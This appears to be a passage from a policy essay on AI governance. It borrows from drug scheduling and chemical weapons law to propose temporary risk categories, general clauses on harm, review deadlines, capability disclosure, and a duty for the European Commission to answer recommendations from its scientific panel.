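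The main difficulty is telling developers what to test. A drug order can identify a molecule exactly, and any well-equipped laboratory can test for it. Emotional dependence had no agreed test in 2024, so each company would have chosen its own and the results might not have been comparable. The AI Office could have asked for simpler information first, such as how many users talked to a chatbot for several hours a day or showed signs of distress when the chatbot changed.

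Sudden rules are also more disruptive for AI than for most new street drugs, which have no lawful market. A developer may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model when the regulator adds an emergency category. To limit the disruption, the regulator could impose a temporary testing requirement immediately but give developers more time to add new safeguards unless the danger was imminent.

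The fentanyl example suggests that a temporary category needs a firm end date. If officials can renew it repeatedly, they have little reason to complete the assessment. A better rule would let the category expire unless the panel had published its findings and the Commission had proposed a permanent change. A serious danger could then drop off the list because the assessors were short of staff, so the law could allow one extension, as American drug law does.

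### General clauses for AI

California nearly adopted a general clause for AI in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 listed several critical harms and also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. Wiener's SB 53 became law a year later without such a clause.

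Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues make a broader case for general wording in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend that regulators first require developers to follow high-level safety principles, monitor compliance closely, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves, because detailed rules quickly go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. They accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

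AI rules can't simply copy the chemical weapons ban, because the ban depends on purpose. Investigators can try to prove that a government made a nerve agent for use in war. But nobody intends to lose control of an AI model, and a model that helps design a pathogen can have the same capabilities as one that helps design a vaccine. An AI clause would therefore have to refer to effects, such as a foreseeable risk of mass casualties, and to the care the developer took.

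Judging effects is harder than judging purpose when the harm hasn't happened yet. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model creates a serious risk, and a company that agreed with the wrong one could face a large fine. Governor Hochul's complaint that New York's original bill was too vague would apply here too.

A workable clause could impose light duties at first. The EU code already requires its signatories to look for unlisted risks, and a law could extend that duty to every large developer. A company that found a serious unlisted danger would have to tell the regulator and explain its response. Developers could face fines for inadequate safeguards only after the regulator had confirmed in writing that the clause covered the danger. They would then know which dangers could lead to fines, but the clause would do little against a danger that caused harm before anyone reported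 it.

### Deadlines and a duty to answer

Deadlines are easier to adopt for AI because nobody has to define the hazard first. A panel could have six weeks to summarise the evidence on a new danger, even if it concluded that nobody had measured the danger properly. The UN panel published its first brief 67 days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, so a six-week deadline would be demanding but not unrealistic.

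A review needs a deadline for finishing as well as for starting, or a two-yearly review can take five years. The decision-maker also needs a deadline, since the Commission took longer to adopt the delegated act on 2-MMC than the experts took to assess the drug. An AI assessment might sometimes need a new test, and a right to request an extension with reasons, like the drug agency's, would suit that case well.

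Any deadline still depends on someone noticing the danger. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues propose an equivalent of the drug warning system for AI. A central office would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers, then pass the important ones to the agencies able to respond. Evidence is harder to get for AI than for drugs. Customs officers can seize a drug without the seller's help, but AI companies hold much of the early evidence and may fear that reporting it will delay a release or reveal trade secrets. Mandatory reporting and protection for confidential information would help.

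The easiest change would be to require a named body to respond to recommendations. The Commission must explain a decision not to list a substance after a risk assessment under the drug rules, but it can close a scientific panel alert under the AI Act without giving reasons and leave an outdated compute threshold in place indefinitely. Parliament and the Council could require the Commission to respond publicly within six weeks whenever a majority of the panel recommended a new category or threshold. The Commission could still refuse because the evidence was weak, so the duty would work even for hazards that are hard to measure.

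The AI Office has few staff, and writing answers would take time that some of them could spend investigating models. Requiring a majority of the panel to support each request would limit the number of requests, but it would also prevent a minority of specialists who had noticed a risk early from getting an answer. One third of the members, the share already needed to seek company documents, might be a better threshold for requiring an answer.
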